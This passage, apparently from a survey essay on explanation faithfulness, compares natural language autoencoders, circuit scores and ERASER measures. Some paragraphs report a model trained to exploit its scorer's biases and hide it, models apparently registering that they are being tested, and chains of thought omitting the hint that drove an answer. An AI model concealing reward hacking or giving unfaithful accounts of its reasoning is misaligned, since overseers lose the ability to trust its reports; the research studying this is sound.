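A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction from the text was no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

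Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. Later in training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial behaviour. The text is readable mainly because of these two measures, which teach the verbaliser to write explanations that are reasonable by another model's standards. The reconstruction score does not measure whether readers find the text convincing.

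### The developers' evaluation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether the descriptions contain information that the activation ought to hold, such as the topic of the text or a user's occupation. Performance on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one text classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

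They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only a little, so the pair did not seem to rely on exact wording.

The descriptions often contain false details. One wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent replication, reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and to confirm them by other methods.

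Some of the researchers' own confirmations are impressive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, as the model completed a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activation, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

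The method also helped automated auditors discover why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Auditors with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but they could be useful without accurately describing the model's reasoning.

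### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score can't establish faithfulness, because the reconstructor only has to work out which activation the text refers to. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

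Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments, but other researchers have found evidence for their distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Slava Chalnev's test of a closely related method. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as a sign that the two models were working together properly, not that the descriptions were good.

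In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims, although the overall reconstructions were good (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 2 per cent is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and not on the details.

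In the replication, researchers also trained an NLA first on false descriptions of each text, written by Claude, and then as usual. It reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA first trained on ordinary descriptions, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were false. One likely reason is that Claude still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary descriptions, which deals with the last token, scored 0.67. A correct quotation may therefore identify the activation well enough for an otherwise false description to score highly. The experiment used one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

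Further training does not necessarily make the descriptions more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. Training should therefore favour true claims, but the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. In the replication's ordinary NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main stage of training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and also found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

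Lek and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text supports it. For example, a wrong name from the right dynasty may still help to indicate the subject. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, over 75 per cent of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could choose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A true statement about what the model being explained was planning could count as unsupported if the text gave no sign of it, so the 75 per cent figure is not an error rate for claims about that model's reasoning.

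False statements can also become a code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly, and in all five runs the reconstructor came to depend on certain false statements. A separately trained reconstructor depended on them far less, so the two models trained together had apparently developed their own convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing test might miss such a code, because paraphrasing a false statement preserves its content.

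### Testing what the prose claims

Šekrst and Geld's imagined description somewhat overstates the problem in one respect. They suppose that a statement about the activation's role can stay in the text without helping the reconstruction. But descriptions have a limited length, so useless words take up space that training could use for something else. In the replication, researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, and training removed it from all of them in under 100 steps. A statement that survives training may therefore carry some information, though the experiment with false descriptions shows that it can do so without being true.

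The rabbit experiment supports a stronger claim, because changing the words changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that the new words pointed to a different activation, and that researchers learned what the activation does by observing the model, not from the reconstruction score. They are right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also corroborated each case study by another method.

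The disagreement matters most for claims that are hard to check, such as the claim that a model believes researchers are testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had such a description, and on seven of these 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark.

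This objection is less convincing for a third experiment, in which the researchers added a direction derived from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. This made the model mention tests more often, and adding the opposite direction made it mention them less often. Unfamiliar formatting can't easily explain that result. But the direction might represent only the topic of testing, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

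Readers may not notice these distinctions, because a fluent paragraph looks like a finished explanation. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the technical paper warns that individual claims are often false. Jacovi and Goldberg saw a similar risk when a judge trusts a convincing explanation. It also arises when models explain their own answers in words.

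Šekrst and Geld propose that users separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and mark the latter as hypotheses until someone has tested them. To test one, a researcher would edit the claim, reconstruct the activation from both versions and use the difference to steer the model, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher should be able to use the claim to predict how the model's behaviour will change. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, since even the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate reconstruction or the wrong choice of layer may have caused the failures.

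## Whether the two communities mean the same thing by faithfulness

Researchers in both communities want explanations to be faithful, and both usually test this by removing something and measuring the effect on the model's output. Their tests differ in four ways:

| | Highlighted words in NLP | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the explanation | one prediction | how a model performs a task, over many inputs |
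| What researchers remove | words in the input | activations of components or connections |
| What they score | usually the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong | usually the logit difference in favour of the right answer |
| What a good score supports | the model gives much the same answer from these words | these components perform about as well as the model when the rest is ablated |

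The difference in scoring matters when the model is wrong. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in about 0.7 per cent of IOI sentences. If it chose "John" when the right answer was "Mary", a good highlight should show why it chose "John", and a circuit that chose "Mary" would misrepresent the prediction. But this mismatch would hardly affect Wang and colleagues' score, because they average the logit difference over all sentences before comparing the circuit with the model. Averaging in this way is common in circuit research but not necessary. Geng and colleagues, for example, compared a circuit's probabilities with the model's own.

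The difference in what the two communities explain matters more. A highlight can change from one sentence to the next, but a single circuit has to work for all of them. A circuit can therefore get a good average score and still poorly explain the one prediction a user wants to understand.

### Translating one set of scores into the other

Despite these differences, the main formulas are almost the same. Let T be F(M) − F(∅), the drop in the score when everything is ablated. The ratio for circuit faithfulness can then be rewritten:

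circuit faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / T = 1 − [F(M) − F(C)] / T

The term F(M) − F(C) is the full score minus the score with only the explanation kept. That is the definition of sufficiency in NLP, with components in place of words. A sufficiency of 0 therefore corresponds to a circuit faithfulness of 1. The ratio form of completeness can be rewritten in the same way:

completeness = [F(M without C) − F(∅)] / T = 1 − [F(M) − F(M without C)] / T

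The last bracket is comprehensiveness, the drop when the explanation is removed. Because of the minus sign, high comprehensiveness means a low completeness score, and both are good.

| What researchers remove | Score in NLP | Score for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| everything outside the explanation | sufficiency (good near 0) | circuit faithfulness (good near 1) |
| the explanation | comprehensiveness (good when high) | completeness, ratio form (good near 0) |
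| the same parts from the explanation and from the whole | none | completeness, all-subsets form (gaps should be near 0) |

*ERASER* has no counterpart to the all-subsets form, but it is easy to write one. For every set K of highlighted words, this gap should be small:

|m(rationale without K) − m(text without K)|

If K is empty, the gap is the size of the sufficiency score. If K is the whole rationale, the gap compares an empty text with the full text minus the rationale, which gives much the same information as comprehensiveness. *ERASER*'s two scores therefore cover only the two extreme cases. DeYoung and colleagues remove several sets of words from the full text when they compute the area over the perturbation curve, but they never remove the same words from the rationale and compare the results.

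The cases in between can matter for words as well as for components. Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.9 of being positive if it contains "never" together with "dull" or "slow", and 0.1 otherwise. The review is "never dull or slow", and the highlight is "never dull". The highlight alone scores 0.9, so its sufficiency is 0. Removing it leaves "or slow", which scores 0.1, so its comprehensiveness is 0.8. Both scores are as good as they can be, although "slow" would have worked as well as "dull". If K is "dull", removing it from both the highlight and the review leaves "never", which scores 0.1, and "never or slow", which still scores 0.9. This gap of 0.8 shows that the highlight omits "slow", which the model can use in place of "dull".

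*ERASER* has no score for minimality either. A highlight that covers the whole text has perfect sufficiency, just as the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit. DeYoung and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the highlight in advance.

### Both tests on one sentence

Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Suppose that an NLP researcher wants to know which of the three names explains the prediction "Mary", and masks names while leaving the other words in place. Another researcher tests a circuit for the same sentence by ablating activations. The numbers in this table are invented:

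| Explanation | Score used | Full model | Explanation kept alone | Explanation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "Mary" | probability of "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| a circuit of attention heads | logit difference | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The highlight has a sufficiency of 0.04 and a comprehensiveness of 0.49, both excellent. If the logit difference is 0 when everything is ablated, the circuit has a faithfulness of 3.5/4.0, or about 0.88, and a completeness ratio of 0.4/4.0, or 0.1, which are also good. The NLP formulas would give the circuit a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 3.6.

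Yet the highlight leaves out the repeated "John", which GPT-2 small uses to rule John out. It scores well because masking both occurrences of "John" leaves only one name, so the model no longer has to make the choice that the researcher wants explained. Replacing the second "John" with a new name such as "Tom" would be a better test, because two candidates would remain and neither would be repeated. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they took replacement activations from sentences with three different names. The two tests can therefore disagree because they use different replacements, even apart from the fact that one tests words and the other tests components.

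The result also depends on the choice of score. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the subject, the average probability of the right name rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64. A probability can rise because the model assigns more probability to names in general, which has little effect on the logit difference.

Even a better highlight could not replace the circuit, because a highlight on "John" would not show whether the model uses the name or its position. Masking the word removes both. Wang and colleagues separated them by changing what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the heads passed on information about an unrelated name in the same position, and to −0.99 when they passed on the right name but the wrong position. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name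 first appeared than on which name it is.

### The case for one meaning

The best evidence that the communities share a meaning comes from Miller and colleagues, who adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of faithfulness and their view that it is a matter of degree. Miller and colleagues use a separate word, "fidelity", for the similarity of outputs that they measure. On this account, faithfulness is the goal, and circuit scores are one way to estimate progress towards it.

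Wang and colleagues' aims fit this account. They introduce their three criteria because explanations of models can easily mislead, citing Jain and Wallace's paper on attention. They describe the criteria as ensuring "structural correspondence between the circuit and the model", which is much closer to the general sense of faithfulness than to a match between outputs.

The two communities' tests also follow similar logic. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, an explanation must not lead to different decisions from the model's. Circuit faithfulness is a graded version of this rule, since researchers can run a circuit like a model, and its score falls as its performance departs from the original model's.

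### The case for two meanings

However, Wang and colleagues themselves define a circuit as faithful if it "can perform the task as well as the whole model", without mentioning reasoning. They even describe their naive circuit as faithful while using it as an example of an incomplete circuit.

Wang and colleagues' preprint cites Jain and Wallace but neither Jacovi and Goldberg nor *ERASER*. They are therefore less likely to have taken the term directly from the NLP papers that had defined it. This is weak evidence about what they meant, because people can use a word in an established sense without citing its source, and Wang and colleagues do not say where they got it. Miller and colleagues' citation is also limited evidence, because they made the connection two years later and could not settle what the term meant in the earlier paper.

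Redundant circuits provide a stronger argument. In the toy model with two identical chains, C1 gives the same outputs as the whole model, so under the model assumption it would be a faithful explanation. Wang and colleagues call C1 faithful too, but reject it as incomplete because the model also uses C2. Their completeness criterion therefore depends on a distinction that the model assumption rules out.

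This shows a conflict between two tests more than between two communities. Jacovi and Goldberg only described the model assumption, and Lyu and colleagues, who work in NLP, reject it. Comprehensiveness would also reveal the problem with C1, because removing C1 leaves the score at 4, a drop of 0. NLP researchers who report both of *ERASER*'s scores therefore need not accept C1.

The two communities differ mostly in what they use the word "faithfulness" to name. In NLP, it usually names the goal, and the scores have other names, such as sufficiency. In circuit research, it often names one of the scores. Miller and colleagues use it both ways in the same paper. The two communities can therefore agree that explanations should reflect a model's reasoning and still misunderstand each other when someone reports that a circuit is "87 per cent faithful". In NLP terms, that figure measures sufficiency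 but not comprehensiveness.

### ERASER's scores on the IOI circuit

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, part of a master's thesis, Mahale (2026) remarks that the two traditions have developed largely in isolation and tries to bring them together. Mahale aimed to turn findings about the IOI circuit into readable sentences and to score the attention heads cited in them with measures adapted from *ERASER*.

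Mahale used 50 IOI sentences, made from 25 pairs of names and two templates. Mahale swapped the positions of the names in each sentence, which reversed the model's preference, and then restored the original activation of one head at a time. Together, the six heads that restored the most accounted for 61.4 per cent of the logit difference. They include name movers, S-inhibition heads and backup name movers.

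| How the six heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| restoring activations | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

In this table, high sufficiency is good because Mahale reports the share of the logit difference that the heads account for, not the drop. Mahale concludes that the six heads are sufficient but not necessary, because backup mechanisms take over when those heads are ablated. That would fit Wang and colleagues' discovery of the backup heads.

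The comparison with random heads casts doubt on this conclusion. Ablating six random heads did slightly more damage on average than ablating the six chosen ones, so the comprehensiveness score is no evidence that the chosen heads matter more than others. On the combined score, the chosen heads beat the random ones by only 0.4 points. Mahale emphasises their much larger advantage over heads selected by attention.

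The perfect sufficiency score is also hard to interpret. *ERASER*'s test, like the test of circuit faithfulness, runs the model with only the explanation intact. Mahale instead adds up the heads' separate contributions and divides the total by the logit difference. This can count the same information twice, because the S-inhibition heads affect the answer largely by directing the name movers. Mahale also does not explain how heads that account for 61.4 per cent of the logit difference can be 100 per cent sufficient on all 50 sentences. The calculation may have capped the scores at 100.

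Redundancy complicates such scores. Head 10 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues classed as a backup name mover, appeared in 82 per cent of cases where comprehensiveness was low. Adding this head to the explanation slightly lowered the combined score, to 34.4 per cent, although it should have helped.

Mahale then compared sentences written from a template with sentences written by a language model. The language model's sentences scored 99 per cent for quality and the template's scored 60 per cent. But the score only checks whether a sentence mentions particular heads, the percentages of attention, the prediction and both names. It therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, and it doesn't measure plausibility either, since nobody asked readers whether the sentences convinced them. One of the language model's sentences explains the answer "Mary" by saying that a head gives Mary 66.5 per cent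 of its attention and John 7.0 per cent. This may be true of the head, but attention weights are the kind of evidence that Jain and Wallace had disputed.

The study shows that *ERASER*'s formulas can be applied to components, as the algebra suggested. It also shows that the comparison with random components is essential, because without it the same figures would look like a clear case of a sufficient circuit with backups.

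### When the model writes its own explanation

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. The general definition still applies, so such an explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led the model to its answer. How researchers can test this depends on when the model writes the explanation.

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Deleting the explanation therefore changes nothing, so researchers cannot directly apply the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the model writes its reasoning first, in a chain of thought, it can use those steps to produce the answer, and researchers can change or delete steps to see whether the answer changes. But a chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit something important. For example, a hint in the prompt might push the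 model towards an answer, while the written steps leave out the hint and give only reasons that sound acceptable.

Many tests of written explanations change the input instead. In one, researchers insert an adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes but the new explanation does not mention the inserted word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) note that this test checks only whether the explanation mentions the word, not whether it gives the word the right role. In the 2024 preprint, they add that a model could pass by repeating the whole question in every explanation. An explanation also passes when the inserted word does not change the answer. With models trained to follow instructions, this happened for 10 to 70 per cent of the questions. Many of the passes therefore show only that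 the answer was stable.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that most such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together under various changes, rather than whether the explanations match the model's reasoning. Two groups have since used methods from mechanistic interpretability to try to get closer to the reasoning. Both start from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

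### Patching the answer and the explanation

Yeo and colleagues use activation patching to check whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same internal activations. In one of their examples, the model reads that two girls are decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains. It then has to decide whether this implies that the girls are in a room with red curtains. The test has four steps:

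1. The model answers the question and then explains its answer.
2. The researchers change "blue" to "red" in the description, which reverses the right answer and makes the original one less likely.
3. They restore the original activation at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of the original answer recovers. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a table of effects.
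4. They make a second table in the same way for the words of the explanation, and compute the cosine similarity of the two tables.

They call the result causal faithfulness. It is 1 if the two patterns of effects are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. They replace words instead of adding random noise to the activations because noise can disrupt how the model handles the whole task. In their check, noise left the model scoring two answers almost equally, whereas replacing words reversed which one it scored higher.

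Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma-2 models of three sizes, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from −6 to 51. The version trained to follow instructions scored higher in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by only three points.

Other tests give different rankings. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP makes a similar comparison using the Shapley values of the input words. On a set of common-sense questions, CC-SHAP gave the smallest instruction-trained model 74 and the largest 15, while causal faithfulness gave them 25 and 37. Yeo and colleagues argue that Shapley values are less reliable because computing them involves many unnatural combinations of words. This objection is reasonable and resembles the one to erased text in NLP, but it doesn't show that their own score measures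 faithfulness.

The score's main weakness is that it compares where the important activations are without directly testing whether the explanation is true. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 and its description of carrying the 1 presumably both depend on the digits in the question, so the two tables might be similar even though the description is false. Comparing layers as well as tokens makes the test stricter, but two different computations can use the same layers.

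An example from the preprint suggests that a poor explanation can also score higher than a better one. Asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, both versions of the largest model chose "loving couple". The instruction-trained version explained that a loving couple provides a supportive environment, and its explanation scored 0.56. The basic version wrote, rather confusingly, that birth, sex and adoption are related to parents but that "loving couple" describes parents best, and its explanation scored 0.70. The confusing explanation could be the more faithful one, since a model may well choose an answer by comparing the options. But the score can't establish this, because it doesn't test whether the model compared them.

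The preprint also compares causal faithfulness with GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility. The two were positively correlated on both datasets, and the instruction-trained models tended to do well on both measures. Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small. The correlation could also arise because more capable models do better on both measures, which would not help a user decide which of one model's explanations to trust. As one of the six ratings that made up the plausibility score, GPT-4o rated whether the explanation accurately reflected how the model made its decision. GPT-4o had no access to the model's internals, so it could only judge how accurate the explanation seemed.

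### Comparing an explanation with decoded activations

In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object that patching identifies which parts of the network are involved in both outputs, but not what those parts represent. They therefore compare the content of an explanation with that of the model's activations.

They chose questions with one intermediate step. To complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is", a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he came from Sweden. After answering, the model writes a short justification, and another language model extracts the intermediate name from that justification. The researchers then take the activations at the last token of "Persona" from seven fairly early layers, where earlier work had located the first step. They insert each activation into a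 prompt in place of a word and have the model describe the activation. If the name in the justification appears in any of the seven descriptions, they count the justification as faithful.

This design separates faithfulness from correctness. A justification that names Bergman is correct but unfaithful if the model reached "Sweden" without his name appearing in its activations. Bhan and colleagues call this case an "explainer parrot", because the model repeats the expected explanation once it has the answer. A justification that names the wrong director can be faithful if the same wrong name appears in the activations.

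| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24.7% | 28.9% |
| Justifications that name the right intermediate step | 62.3% | 52.9% |
| Justifications counted as faithful | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Decoded descriptions that contain the right intermediate step | 17.8% | 21.6% |

The models named the right intermediate step far more often than the researchers could find the named step in the activations. This would be expected if the models often reconstructed a sensible reason afterwards. But the decoding found the right name in only about a fifth of cases (last row), so it may have missed names that were present, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that the set of activations may have been too small.

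The test can also pass an unfaithful explanation, because the model may not have used a name that researchers can decode from its activations. The word "Persona" might activate a representation of Bergman even if the model had memorised the film's country directly. To rule this out, the researchers would have to change the activation to represent a different director and check whether the country changed too, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California.

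Bhan and colleagues' percentages are also inconsistent. The shares of correct justifications they report separately for right and wrong answers imply overall shares of about 50 and 41 per cent, not the 62.3 and 52.9 they give. They sort the cases with a right answer into five categories that should cover every possibility, but the percentages add up to 72 for the smaller model and 104 for the larger one. These discrepancies are too small to explain the gap between correctness and measured faithfulness, but they make the finer breakdown unreliable.

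Bhan and colleagues accept that their method still measures a form of self-consistency, between the text and the decoded activations. But the method tests a specific claim about an intermediate step, so it comes closer to the general definition of faithfulness than comparing outputs does. In this respect it resembles explanatory faithfulness more than circuit faithfulness.

### Giving the criteria separate names

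If one word covers a goal and several measurements, a natural remedy is to name the measurements separately. Barez and colleagues attempt this in their survey. They propose evaluating mechanistic explanations on five dimensions, most of which have close relatives in NLP:

| Dimension | What it concerns | An example of a measure | Closest relative in NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | average error in the predicted effects | infidelity |
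| Completeness | how much of the behaviour the components account for | share of inputs on which ablating them has a meaningful effect | comprehensiveness |
| Stability | whether findings survive irrelevant changes | consistency of effects across paraphrases | tests based on the prediction assumption |
| Causal validity | whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | share of performance kept when the rest is ablated | sufficiency and comprehensiveness |
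| Human interpretability | whether people can understand and use the explanation | improvement in people's predictions of the model | forward simulation |

In this scheme, the IOI circuit's 87 per cent is a sufficiency score, which falls under causal validity. Attribution faithfulness is narrower than either of the older uses of "faithfulness". It applies mainly to methods that score components numerically, and measures whether those scores predict what happens when researchers intervene.

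An explanation can do well on this measure and still be unhelpful. In the toy model with two chains, ablating any single component has no effect, so a method that gave every component a score of 0 would have no error if researchers tested the components one at a time, even though the two chains together produce the model's output. Barez and colleagues' formula also allows researchers to test sets of components, which would expose the mistake if they chose the right sets.

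Their "completeness" also differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion. The coverage measure removes the whole circuit at once, so it misses the same kind of omission as the ratio form. For example, a circuit with a detector and only one of the two copying components that the detector feeds would have perfect coverage.

The separation is also not quite consistent. Earlier in the survey, Barez and colleagues report that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient, but their framework assigns those two properties to causal validity. One of their measures of attribution faithfulness restores a component's activation and records how much of the behaviour returns. That measure doesn't use importance scores, and it is close to the test of sufficiency. Researchers who adopt the framework will still need to state the formula for a measure as well as its name.

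Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, and the clearest gain from their framework is that it assesses human interpretability separately from faithfulness. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors, and whether different people interpret it in the same way. Moving the first of these, forward simulation, out of the tests of faithfulness is sensible, because its result also depends on how well people understand the explanation. None of the proposed measures records whether people find an explanation convincing, so plausibility alone does not count in an explanation's favour.
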